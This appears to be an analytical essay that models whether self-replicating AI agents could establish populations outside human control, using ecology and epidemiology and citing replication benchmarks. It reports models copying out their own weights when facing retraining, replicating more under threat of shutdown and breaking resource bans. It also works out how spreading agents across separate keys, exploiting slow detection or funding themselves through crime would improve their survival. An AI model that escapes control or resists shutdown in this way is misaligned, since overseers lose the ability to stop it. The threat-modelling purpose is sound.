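Releasing more animals mainly protects a population against bad luck. Sol and colleagues suggest that a larger brain might do that too, by keeping more adults alive, and that it might turn a shrinking population into a growing one by helping the animals find food.

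### What this means for AI agents

AI agents vary enormously in their ability to reproduce, whereas released animals hardly vary in this respect. Many agents have little or no such ability. An agent that summarises contracts for a law firm cannot pay for its own computing and stops when the firm stops paying. Another might be able to copy itself to a second server but be unable to rent a third.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people release agents on 2,000 occasions, half the time in groups of 10 and half the time in groups of 100. In one release out of ten, the agents can sustain themselves. For those agents, releasing 100 instead of 10 raises the chance of establishment from 10% to 55%, in line with the multiplier from the animal experiments. In the other releases, the agents always die out.

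| | Releases of 10 that establish | Releases of 100 that establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that can't sustain themselves | 0 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Agents that can | 10 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

Over all 2,000 releases, the large groups establish 5.5% of the time and the small groups 1%. Agents that can sustain themselves establish 32.5% of the time, and the others never do, so this ability predicts establishment far better than group size does. But an analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that numbers explain everything, because every agent in that row has the ability. The ecologists' records are similar to that row, because nearly all the species in them can sustain themselves.

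The finding that numbers often predict establishment better than traits carries over, at most, to AI agents that can already sustain themselves. A threat modeller should first ask whether an agent's replacement ratio (new agents added for each one lost) can exceed one in the environment where it would run. If it can't, and working in a group doesn't change that, the number of agents is a poor guide to whether they will establish themselves.

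This objection is weaker for deliberate releases. Someone who launches a self-replicating worm will probably test it beforehand and choose a model that can replicate, much as people chose mammals that bred well. Those agents would resemble the species in the ecological records, and the size of the release could decide whether they become established. An agent that somebody leaves running by mistake has not been selected this way.

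Better models will also make the ecological finding more relevant. While few agents can sustain themselves, knowing which ones can is more useful than knowing how many are running. If cheap, ordinary models gain this ability, it will no longer distinguish one agent from another, and the number released will become a better predictor, as it is for birds.

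## Calculating the chance that agents acting independently establish themselves

If agents act independently, a short calculation shows how much releasing more of them raises the chance that they establish themselves, and when adding more stops raising it. Here "independently" means that each agent copies itself without help and that losing one agent doesn't affect the others. The rates in the examples below are invented.

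Call each released agent a founder, and call the founder, its copies, their copies and so on its line. If a line has a chance p of lasting indefinitely, it has a chance 1 − p of dying out. With N founders, the chance that every line dies out is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one lasts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Predicting invasions* (Leung, Drake and Lodge, 2004) used a model of this kind to forecast where zebra mussels would invade. The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter on organisms in ships' ballast water, sets out the derivation.

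If p is 1%, there is a 10% chance that at least one of ten founders will establish itself. The chance rises to 63% with 100 founders and is close to 100% with 1,000. N has to include every founder released during the period. If p is one in a million, releasing 1,000 founders a day gives a 31% chance of establishment within a year. The National Academies point out that repeated introductions with any chance above zero will succeed eventually, so an estimate must specify a time period.

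### From copying and losses to a founder's chance

The value of p depends on how fast agents copy themselves and how fast they disappear. In a birth-death process, the standard model for this, each agent makes copies at an average rate b and disappears at an average rate d, regardless of how many others are running.

Let e be the chance that one founder's line dies out. Either the founder disappears before it makes a copy, or it makes a copy first. It disappears first with probability d/(b + d), which ends the line. It copies first with probability b/(b + d), which leaves two agents, and both of their lines then have to die out, with probability e². Therefore:

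e = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × e²

The equation has two solutions, e = 1 and e = d/b. The chance that the line has already died out starts at zero and rises over time, so it settles at the smaller solution. If b is greater than d, that is d/b, and p = 1 − d/b. If b is equal to d or smaller, e is 1 and p is zero. Above replacement, the chance for N founders is therefore:

P = 1 − (d/b)^N

Epidemiologists use the same formula for new diseases, replacing b/d with R₀, the average number of people one case infects. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) describes how researchers used the formula to estimate the chance of sustained Ebola transmission if the virus reached Nigeria. The formula requires independent lines and plenty of people still to infect. For agents, the second condition means plenty of computers they could still run on.

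| Founders | Replacement ratio (b/d) | Chance for one founder's line | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 9% | 99% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 97% |
| Any number | 0.9 | 0% | 0% in the long run |

In this model, fifty agents with a replacement ratio of 1.1 are slightly more likely to establish themselves than five with a ratio of 2. One founder with a ratio of 2 has about the same chance as seven with a ratio of 1.1, or 70 with a ratio of 1.01. A 95% chance takes 5 founders at a ratio of 2, 32 at 1.1 and 302 at 1.01. At a ratio of 1 or below, no number of founders is enough, so numbers can make up for low capability only when agents more than replace themselves.

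Crawley and Tanaka show how capability affects the replacement ratio. When agents in their model don't collaborate, each one tries to add others once per round and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the population disappears each round, for instance because credentials expire or someone revokes permissions. The replacement ratio is κq/μ, so the population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, because doubling the population doubles both additions and losses.

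Suppose each success adds one agent and 10% of agents disappear each round. Agents that succeed 11% of the time have a ratio of gains to losses of 1.1, so 50 of them would almost certainly establish themselves. Agents that succeed 9% of the time have a ratio of 0.9 and would die out. A test of 100 attempts couldn't reliably tell the two apart, because its standard error would be about three percentage points. An evaluator would need about 3,600 attempts to reduce it to half a point. The result would apply only to that loss rate. If defenders became half as effective and 5% of agents disappeared each round, the weaker agents would have a ratio of 1.8.

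The formula slightly overstates the chance when agents arrive in batches. If each success adds two agents but successes come half as often, the ratio stays at 1.1 and the outcome depends more on luck. The chance that 50 founders establish themselves then falls from 99% to 96%.

Luck matters mostly at the start. Thompson and colleagues simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000 people, each starting from one case with an R₀ of 2. Nearly all the outbreaks infected either no more than 20 people or between 700 and 860. Similarly, a population of agents with a ratio of 1.1 that has grown to 50 has a 99% chance of lasting, even if it started with one founder. The model has no resource limits, so this is the chance of getting through the early period, not of growing forever.

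### What numbers still do below replacement

Agents that make fewer than one copy each on average can still produce some copies before they die out. Epidemiologists see the same pattern in diseases that spread from animals to people but pass poorly between people. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* calls the resulting runs of cases "stuttering chains".

At a ratio of 0.9, a founder makes 0.9 copies on average, those make 0.81 between them, and so on. *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* adds up the series for disease cases:

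1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Each founder therefore leaves ten agents on average, including itself. At a ratio of 0.1, the average would be only 1.1. The average of ten is misleading because 53% of founders disappear without making a copy, and a few long chains account for most of the total.

A short burst of growth is weak evidence that agents can sustain themselves. According to *Modeling spillover dynamics*, even when each case of a disease causes fewer than one new case on average, case numbers can fluctuate enough to look like a new epidemic wave. In the birth-death model, ten agents with a birth-to-death ratio of 0.9 have a 26% chance of reaching 20 before they die out, compared with 72% at a ratio of 1.1. Growth from 100 agents to 200 is much stronger evidence, because at a ratio of 0.9 the chance of it is about 1 in 38,000.

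When each agent makes fewer than one copy on average, larger releases last longer, but not by much. Suppose each agent runs for one day on average and makes 0.9 copies in that time. A release of 10,000 agents has an even chance of dying out within about 73 days, and a release of 100,000 within about 96. Every tenfold increase in the number released adds about 23 days.

#### Continual release

The outcome is different if new founders keep arriving. Bouzalmat, de Saporta and Manou-Abi (2023), in *Parameter estimation for a hidden linear birth and death process with immigration*, model typhoid fever on the island of Mayotte in this way. People catch typhoid from each other and also from contaminated food and water, so new cases keep appearing even if each patient infects fewer than one other person. In such a model, the population settles around an average of:

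releases per day / (d − b)

For the one-day agents, d is 1 and b is 0.9, so the net loss rate is 0.1 a day. If people release 1,000 agents a day, the population settles at 1,000/0.1, or 10,000, because at that size the releases offset the net loss of 1,000 agents a day.

If the releases stopped, this population would shrink to about 1,000 in 23 days and eventually disappear. While they continued, it would look established from the outside, because its size would usually stay within a few hundred of 10,000 and nine in ten of its members would be copies made by other agents. An investigator who finds a stable population of mostly copies therefore still needs to find out whether anyone is adding more.

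Halving the releases would halve the population to 5,000. Raising the loss rate by 10%, from 1 to 1.1 a day, would have the same effect because it doubles the gap between the loss and copying rates. Small errors in estimating either rate matter just as much. If the true loss rate were 0.95, the same releases would sustain 20,000 agents, and at 0.9 the population would have no stable size.

These results depend on steady rates, which real releases may not have. In *Modeling the relationship between propagule pressure and invasion risk*, Wonham, Byers and colleagues (2013) found that ecologists had fairly good models of single releases but much weaker ones of large, repeated releases of many species.

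#### Rescue by a better variant

A population below replacement can also survive if one member changes in a way that lets it more than replace itself. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) calculate its probability for populations that would otherwise go extinct after a sudden environmental change.

If 10,000 founding agents have a ratio of 0.9, they give rise to 90,000 copies, for a total of 100,000 agents. Suppose one copy in 100,000 is a fitter variant with a ratio of 1.1. An average of 0.9 such variants will arise, and each has a 9% chance of founding a lasting line. That makes 0.082 lasting lines on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.082), or about 8%.

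The chance of rescue rises with the number of founders, from 0.8% with 1,000 to 56% with 100,000. The ratio of the original agents also matters, because agents that die out quickly make few copies. At a ratio of 0.5, 10,000 founders make only 10,000 copies, and the chance of rescue falls to 0.9%. *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* likewise identifies the initial population size and the rate of decline as important influences on rescue.

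Continual release gives a variant more time to appear. The steady population of 10,000 makes 9,000 copies a day, so a variant arises about every 11 days, and one in 11 variants founds a lasting line. The chance of rescue reaches 50% after 85 days and 95% after a year. An operator who keeps a failing population going for long enough could therefore end up with one that sustains itself.

The variant rate is the least certain input. Copies of software are usually exact, so accidental variants might hardly ever arise. But an agent could rewrite its own instructions or pick up a new tool, which might produce useful variants much more often than once in 100,000 copies. Orr and Unckless also include the case where the variant is present from the start. If one founder in 10,000 already has the better configuration, a release of 10,000 has about a 9% chance of rescue from these existing variants alone.

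A variant also has to pass on its advantage. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* studies populations in which this happens only some of the time. For example, an agent might learn to avoid account checks but store the method in a memory file that one in ten of its copies doesn't receive. The ratio for agents with the method would then drop from 1.1 to 0.99, and the advantage would eventually die out.

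### When small groups do worse than the formula predicts

The basic formula gives every founder the same chance regardless of how many others there are. Leung and colleagues added a number, c, to allow for Allee effects:

P = 1 − exp(−αN^c)

Here α is −ln(1 − p), which is almost the same as p when p is small. If c is 1, this is the basic formula written differently. If c is greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped, so small releases have a low chance of establishing themselves, and the chance then climbs steeply as releases get larger. The National Academies say modellers must estimate α and c together. The table compares two curves that both give 50 founders a 50% chance.

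| Founders | Chance if c = 1 | Chance if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 3% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 94% |

If c were really 2, releases of five agents would succeed 0.7% of the time. Someone who observed only those releases and used the basic formula, which assumes that c is 1, would predict a 13% chance of success for 100 founders, when the actual chance would be 94%.

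Leung and colleagues fitted their model to records of zebra mussels in 1,589 Michigan lakes from 1992 to 1996, using boat traffic to estimate how many mussels arrived. They tested it on invasions from the next five years. The model gave lakes that were later invaded an average probability of invasion four times that of the other lakes when it included the Allee effect, and twice that of the other lakes when it didn't. Because the test used new data, it is good evidence that c matters for mussels, though we can't use it to estimate c for software.

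Agents don't need mates, but they could have an Allee effect for another reason. The National Academies describe a study of water fleas, which can reproduce without mating. In simulations based on laboratory measurements, the curve was S-shaped when predators were present but not when they were absent. Each predator takes time to catch and eat its prey, so a larger group loses a smaller share of its members.

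Human defenders have limited time too. Suppose a population of agents would grow by 1% a day if nobody intervened, and a response team can shut down five agents a day. A population of 200 gains two a day and loses five, so it shrinks. A population above 500 gains agents faster than the team can remove them. This threshold exists even though these agents never cooperate, unlike those in Crawley and Tanaka's main model.

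### When agents fail together

The basic formula often overestimates the chance that a large release will establish itself. If a release has a 10% chance, the formula predicts 65% for one ten times as large. The multiplier from Cassey and colleagues gives 55%, and the one from the bird records gives 22%. Much of the gap probably arises because animals released together face the same conditions. *Quantifying invasion risk* (Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues, 2014) shows that when some sites are much worse than others, the success rate of large releases falls the most.

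Between 1969 and 1984, Australian government scientists released dung beetles across the country to break down cattle dung. In *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, Duncan (2016) compared two of the species. The number of *Onthophagus gazella* in a release ranged from 53 to 7,380 but hardly affected whether the beetles established themselves. The average temperature in the wettest quarter of the year mattered much more. All 37 releases at sites below 15 °C failed, and all 172 at sites above 25 °C succeeded.

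At most sites, *Onitis alexis* had a low but nonzero chance of establishing itself. Duncan estimated that a single beetle had an average chance of 0.19% of founding a lasting line. Putting that average into the basic formula gives an 11% chance of establishment for the smallest release, of 60 beetles, and 98% for the largest, of 2,000. Larger releases succeeded more often, but the number released was still a poor predictor of which particular releases would succeed.

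A group of agents can depend just as completely on one condition. If they all got in through the same software flaw, one patch could shut them all out. If they all run on one stolen key, revoking it stops them all. Suppose this happens early on with probability s, before the agents have found an alternative. The chance of establishment becomes:

P = (1 − s) × [1 − (d/b)^N]

If s is 30%, the chance that 50 agents with a ratio of 1.1 establish themselves falls from 99% to 69%. For a million agents using the same key, the chance would be 70%. Once a release is large enough to survive ordinary bad luck, adding agents barely improves its chance, because they all share the same weakness.

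Spreading the same 50 agents across several keys helps much more, provided that defenders find and revoke each key independently:

| Separate keys | Agents per key | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 69% |
| 2 | 25 | 87% |
| 5 | 10 | 94% |
| 50 | 1 | 96% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few keys. But agents with 50 different keys still share a weakness if they all rely on the same unpatched program. A threat modeller should therefore count both the agents and the separate ways the whole group could fail.

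Repeated launches don't help if the same obstacle stops each one. Haccou and Serra (2021), in *Establishment versus population growth in spatio-temporally varying environments*, note that successful establishment often follows repeated invasions. But someone who relaunches a worm every day through a flaw that defenders have already patched will fail every time.

The risk of a shared failure can also recur. Mathematicians model this by adding "catastrophes" to the birth-death process, as in *On the first-visit-time problem for birth and death processes with catastrophes*. If a population has a 1% chance each day of losing every member at once, its chance of lasting a year is below 3%, however large it is. It could improve those odds only by removing the shared weakness or receiving new founders.

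Uncertainty about the replacement ratio has the same effect on an estimate as a shared weakness. Suppose a modeller thinks an AI model's ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. The average chance for a single founder's line is 4.5%, and putting that into the basic formula gives 50 agents a 90% chance of establishment. The correct answer is about 50%, because all 50 agents have the same ratio. The modeller should calculate the chance of establishment for each possible ratio and then average the results.

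## Estimating how many agents are released and how well they survive

A population model needs estimates of how many agents people release, how fast those agents add others, and how fast they disappear. Nobody has measured any of these for agents running outside human control. Companies and researchers have measured related quantities, such as how many people use an agent app or how often an agent copies itself in a laboratory. Modellers can use these figures if they keep track of what each one leaves out.

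### Releases

The biggest counts are of users. DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent application from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 1.54 million daily users by November 4, 2026, up from about 271,000 at the end of September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026). DeepSeek counts the people who connect to its servers. One person might run a single agent for five minutes and another might run twenty all day, so we can't work out the number of agents from this figure.

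The average number of activated agents per Salesforce customer nearly tripled in 14 months, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Salesforce says enterprise AI agent deployments nearly tripled* (2026). That is about 8% growth a month, although an activated agent may sit idle. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* reports that agents' output, measured in the company's own unit of work, grew faster, at 15% a month. Output can rise because each agent does more, so it is a poor substitute for a count of agents. Both figures come from Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses and has an interest in showing growth.

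Registered accounts are worse still. Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that became briefly famous in early 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) gives several counts for it, and they differ by a factor of more than 100:

| What was counted on Moltbook | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents | More than 1.5 million |
| Agents that posted or commented during the study | 184,909 |
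| Active agents in the busiest week | About 124,000 |
| Active agents in a later week | Fewer than 12,400 |
| People controlling the registered agents | About 17,000 |

Even among active Moltbook accounts, most contributed little. In *Form Without Function* (2026), the median agent made four contributions, while the top three together made about 2.2 million. Some accounts may not have been agents, since *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that every account was non-human. Posting on a forum also doesn't increase the number of agents. Few Moltbook accounts clearly count as members of a population in the sense that matters here.

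In 2026, OpenAI ran an unusually large single deployment of ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Dwarkesh Podcast mentions a smaller OpenAI group of 1,200 agents that found a shared message board while looking for ways to cheat on a task. In Axios' *The bot population bomb*, the investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan expects serious use of agents to bring a trillion of them "very quickly", or about 125 for every person alive. The same article describes swarms of agents as expensive and exhausting to run, which is a reason to doubt that their number will grow that fast.

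None of these figures is a count of releases in the ecologists' sense, because nearly all of the agents have an operator who can switch them off. A more useful approach is to pick a scenario and work out the number of founders from it. A worm author's budget limits the number of founders. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the hardware for one copy of a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at $1–2 an hour. At that price, $10,000 runs 100 copies for two to four days, or 1,000 copies for five to ten hours.

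Neglect is the hardest scenario to estimate. If 1.5 million agents have enough access to add others, and one in 10,000 slips out of its operator's control each month, there would be 150 releases a month. At one in a million, there would be one or two. We have no data on that share, so a better count of deployed agents would hardly improve the estimate.

### Additions

Three sets of tests help estimate how fast agents could create other agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, which breaks replication into separate tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were best at obtaining money and computing power,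 and struggled to start a copy of themselves and keep it running.

Scores on separate tasks are a poor guide to how often an agent would complete the whole sequence. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time, if the steps were independent. Some published scores also allow retries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when one success in ten attempts was enough. An agent that succeeds on only 7% of individual attempts would also score above 50% under that rule. AISI warns that the tasks are simpler than those an agent would face outside a test.

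Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents replicate without being asked. They gave 21 models a job on a cluster of machines like those companies use to run online services. In one setting, the agent had to keep an overloaded service responsive. In the other, an automated process was shutting down copies of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep it available. Each model got ten trials per setting.

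In the overload setting, the models in the main results started at least one copy in 70–100% of trials. Starting copies is the normal way to handle an overload, so it is more informative to count the trials in which a model started more copies than the job needed. Qwen-2.5-72b did so in every trial and Claude Sonnet 4 in none, although both replicated successfully every time. But when the agents' own service was under threat, Claude Sonnet 4 started more than it needed in 90% of trials. A modeller therefore can't assume that a copying rate measured in one environment holds in another.

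With only ten trials, a model that never replicates could still have a true replication rate of about 25%. Zhang and colleagues also banned the use of cluster resources, then added a threat of shutdown. They concluded that the threat made one model, o4-mini, more willing to break the ban, but its replication rate rose only from 20% to 30%, or one more trial out of ten. The results from the second setting list several models as replicating in 40–80% of trials but record a total of zero replicas, so I would not base a calculation on those counts.

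*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports the test closest to a full cycle. An agent had to break into another machine, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. In the rows marked "second machine" and "third machine", the attacker was a copy from the previous round.

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 73% |
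| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first machine | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second machine | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third machine | 6% | 1% |

The first column fits a scenario in which someone launches a worm, because they can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. The second column is closer for an agent that nobody has tampered with.

The 81% is Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at installing a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, since Claude's own weights are on its developer's servers. Any further copies would depend on Qwen's success rate, so the Qwen rows, rather than the 81%, are relevant to a population that has to sustain itself. The decline in those rows from 19% to 6% doesn't show that copies get worse, because each round used a different target.

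The conditions favoured the agents. The researchers gave them the target's address, and each target had one simple flaw, no defences, login details stored within reach and enough hardware to run the model. But these models are from May 2026 or earlier, and nobody had tuned them for the task. The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 in under a year, so newer models would probably do better on the same targets.

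Together, the three sets of tests cover most of the cycle, but no single one covers all of it:

| Step | RepliBench | Zhang and colleagues | *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a suitable machine | Buying one, as a separate task | Supplied | Supplied |
| Get access to it | Separate tasks | Supplied | Tested, without defences |
| Start a working copy | Separate tasks | Tested | Tested |
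| Keep the copy running | Simplified tasks | Against one automated process | Not tested |
| Have the copy make copies | Not tested | Not tested | Tested, up to three machines |

How often agents try to replicate matters as well as how often they succeed. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. The number of attempts may therefore be close to zero for accidental releases, but a worm's author can instruct it to try.

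### Losses

An agent that rents its hardware has to earn enough to pay for it. At the prices above, hardware for a model that fits on one A100 graphics processor costs $720–1,440 a month to rent. A model that needs two of the faster H100s costs $3,600–5,760 a month.

Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, thinks that agents could in theory cover such bills with ordinary online work. A single reward for reporting a security flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars, and $20,000 would keep the smaller model running for 14 to 27 months. But companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and copies of one model will tend to find the same flaws, so a thousand copies would earn far less than a thousand times what one would.

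Agents can earn more from crime. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to run 285 to 570 of the smaller agents for a year. But crime also attracts police and security researchers, so an agent that steals to avoid running out of money raises its chance of being shut down.

An agent on stolen hardware pays no rent but risks being discovered, and researchers disagree about how quickly that would happen. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because such models need so much computing. The researchers who ran the break-in tests point out that large file transfers and busy graphics processors are routine at companies that work with AI. Their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and they cite a 2024 industry report that found companies took a median of ten days to detect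 an intrusion. Hintze's argument is stronger for the largest models than for one that fits on a single processor.

Some agents can copy themselves without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. About 50 kilobytes of text files make each agent distinct, while the weights in the break-in tests came to about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. Such an agent can copy itself in seconds and run on free hosting, but it depends on outside companies to keep running. The hosting service can close its account, the model provider can refuse its requests, and a payment company can freeze its money. It may be able to switch to another provider, and an open-weight model or hosting spread over many machines would make it harder to stop.

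A shutdown may not last, either. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a family of malicious software. It was spreading again within a year.

The loss rate probably also changes with the size of the population. Defenders with limited time remove a smaller share of a larger group, but a thousand agents buying computing power or running scams will attract attention that ten would not. There are no data on which effect is stronger, so a modeller who assumes a constant loss rate should also try one that rises with population size and one that falls.

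### The replacement ratio these figures imply

For agents that spread by breaking into machines, the replacement ratio is the number of suitable targets an agent finds in its lifetime multiplied by its chance of success at each. If we take ten days as the lifetime, the break-even points are:

| Success per suitable target | Targets needed per lifetime | One target every |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3 | 3.3 days |
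| 19% | 5.3 | 1.9 days |
| 6% | 17 | 14 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 2.4 hours |

The first three rates come from the break-in tests, and the last is an invented rate for better-defended machines. Copying takes an hour at most, so the constraint in every row is finding machines that have the right hardware, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw the agent can exploit. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* names this as the likely main bottleneck, but the tests didn't measure how hard such machines are to find.

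The ten-day lifetime is also uncertain. It is the time companies typically took to notice intruders of all kinds, but an owner whose graphics processors suddenly slow down might notice within hours. If agents lasted one day, every requirement in the last column would be ten times as demanding. The ratio could be 0.01 or 10 on present evidence, which doesn't justify quoting a single value.

### Whether a self-sustaining population is possible

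In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rohlf had argued a month earlier that this was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because he thought no existing model could find and exploit software flaws well enough. The 2026 break-in tests show that models now can, at least against simple targets.

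His comparison with older computer worms has held up better. Early worms could reach 10% or more of the machines on the internet within hours. Such outbreaks became rarer after companies began patching faster, systems became more varied and defenders learned to respond together. The worms were no less capable, but their environment had become worse for them, much as Minnesota was a poor environment for the partridges.

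Rohlf also doubts that legitimate income would pay for training new models, even if it paid for running existing ones. Agents that could pay only to run existing models could grow in number without becoming more capable.

Developers have given replication less weight as test scores have risen. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Agents running unnoticed inside a developer wouldn't need to rent or break into outside machines, so the break-even table above wouldn't apply to them.

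A separate dispute is about evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes how Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the rabies virus to show that an organism doesn't need intelligence to manipulate a much cleverer one. They also argue that imperfect control makes matters worse over time, because the agents that escape it are the ones that reproduce, as happens with bacteria and antibiotics.

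The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in Quillette that the risk depends on who controls reproduction. He argues that people breed AI systems as they breed dogs, and can select for obedience. He accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, but thinks this is further off than Müller and his colleagues suggest. The two sides disagree less than it appears, since Müller and his colleagues also distinguish breeding from open competition.

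They differ mainly over the effects of breeding. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which didn't help the animals escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help agents escape. This is a good objection to the comparison with dogs, but it shows only that control could weaken, not that it has.

For now, Boudry's description fits almost every agent in the counts above, because people start, pay for and replace these agents. But domestication protects us only if the people selecting the agents want tame ones. Someone writing a worm would select for the ability to spread, and *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions one entrepreneur who already wants to create and release self-replicating agents.

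Evolution also needs variation that copies inherit. Hintze notes that an agent copying its own weights makes exact copies, which can't evolve. To study reproduction that allows variation, he built tiny language models that each write out the code for training their successor. Over three generations, 17 of 60 offspring contained copying errors, and every error was fatal. When he added text that the program never executes, a harmless error passed to later generations. Reproducing by teaching a successor is still too expensive to be practical for a large model.

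Agents that consist of a few text files don't face this obstacle. Such an agent can add a line to its own instructions, and its copies will inherit the change. If a better variant ever saves a population that would otherwise die out, it is more likely to arise among these agents than among those that carry their own weights. But as long as these agents rely on commercial models, they are also the easiest for a provider to cut off.

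## Testing whether many attempts by weaker models can replace a stronger one

An agent that can break into only 6% of suitable machines can make up for it by trying more machines. Similarly, a hundred attempts might solve a single hard task that one attempt usually fails. AI researchers call this repeated sampling. It is the simplest way for numbers to replace capability, because the agents work independently. Agents that communicate may gain more, but testing that requires different evidence.

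### How far extra attempts go

Suppose a model has a chance p_i of solving task i in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. The share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, which researchers call its coverage, is the average over all tasks of:

1 − (1 − p_i)^k

This is the formula for N founders, applied to attempts. The averaging matters here because some tasks are much harder than others. If p_i is zero for a task, that task stays unsolved however large k becomes. Coverage therefore rises towards a ceiling. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) identifies this ceiling as the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving.

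In a hypothetical example, a weak model has a 1% chance of success per attempt on 40% of tasks, and a strong model has a 30% chance on 80% of tasks. Each has no chance on its remaining tasks.

| Attempts per task | Weak model solves | Strong model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 41% |
| 10 | 4% | 78% |
| 100 | 25% | 80% |
| 500 | 40% | 80% |

The weak model needs 92 attempts per task to match one attempt by the strong model. It can never match two.

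A forecast based on the weak model's average success rate would overestimate how many tasks it solves with repeated attempts. If each attempt at every task had a 0.4% chance of success, 500 attempts per task would solve 87% of the tasks, more than twice the true figure. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that using the average always overestimates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty.

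Real tasks differ a lot in how likely a model is to solve them. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each of 29 game-programming tasks. It solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. If it had had the same 38% chance on every task, it should have solved about 22 within three attempts. But it failed all three attempts on eleven of the tasks, and succeeded on all three on ten others.

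Three failures don't prove that a task is impossible. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Cheaper computing can make that many attempts affordable, but it can't help if the chance is exactly zero.

The best evidence that more attempts can replace model size comes from programming. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared models from one family on four sets of programming tasks. Eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter one on all four sets, and took less time. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest set, the smaller model scored 27.5% and the larger one 27.1%.

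The larger model had only one attempt, though. When both models had 50 attempts, the smaller model's success rate on the LiveCodeBench tasks was 5.7 percentage points lower. In another test with 500 attempts, 57% of those tasks still had no correct solution.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much computing power as another generally needs roughly 25 times as much when it runs to reach the same score. This multiple is larger on harder and longer tasks, where larger models gain more from each extra unit of computing.

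A single-attempt score can also rank two models in the wrong order for someone who can run many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that training can raise a model's score on one attempt while reducing the share of tasks it solves within 256 attempts.

### Picking out the right answer

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct, but the correct answer still has to be picked out from the other attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60% to 69%, but the share of problems on which the selection method chose a correct answer stayed at 38%.

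Taking a vote doesn't solve this. Bay and Yearick show that a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, extra attempts only make the vote more likely to be wrong.

In their main comparison, Galanti and colleagues avoided the difficulty by running each program against tests that came with the task. When the small model had to write its own tests, its score on one set of tasks after 50 attempts fell from 67.9% to 53.5%. Many wrong programs passed the same tests as correct ones.

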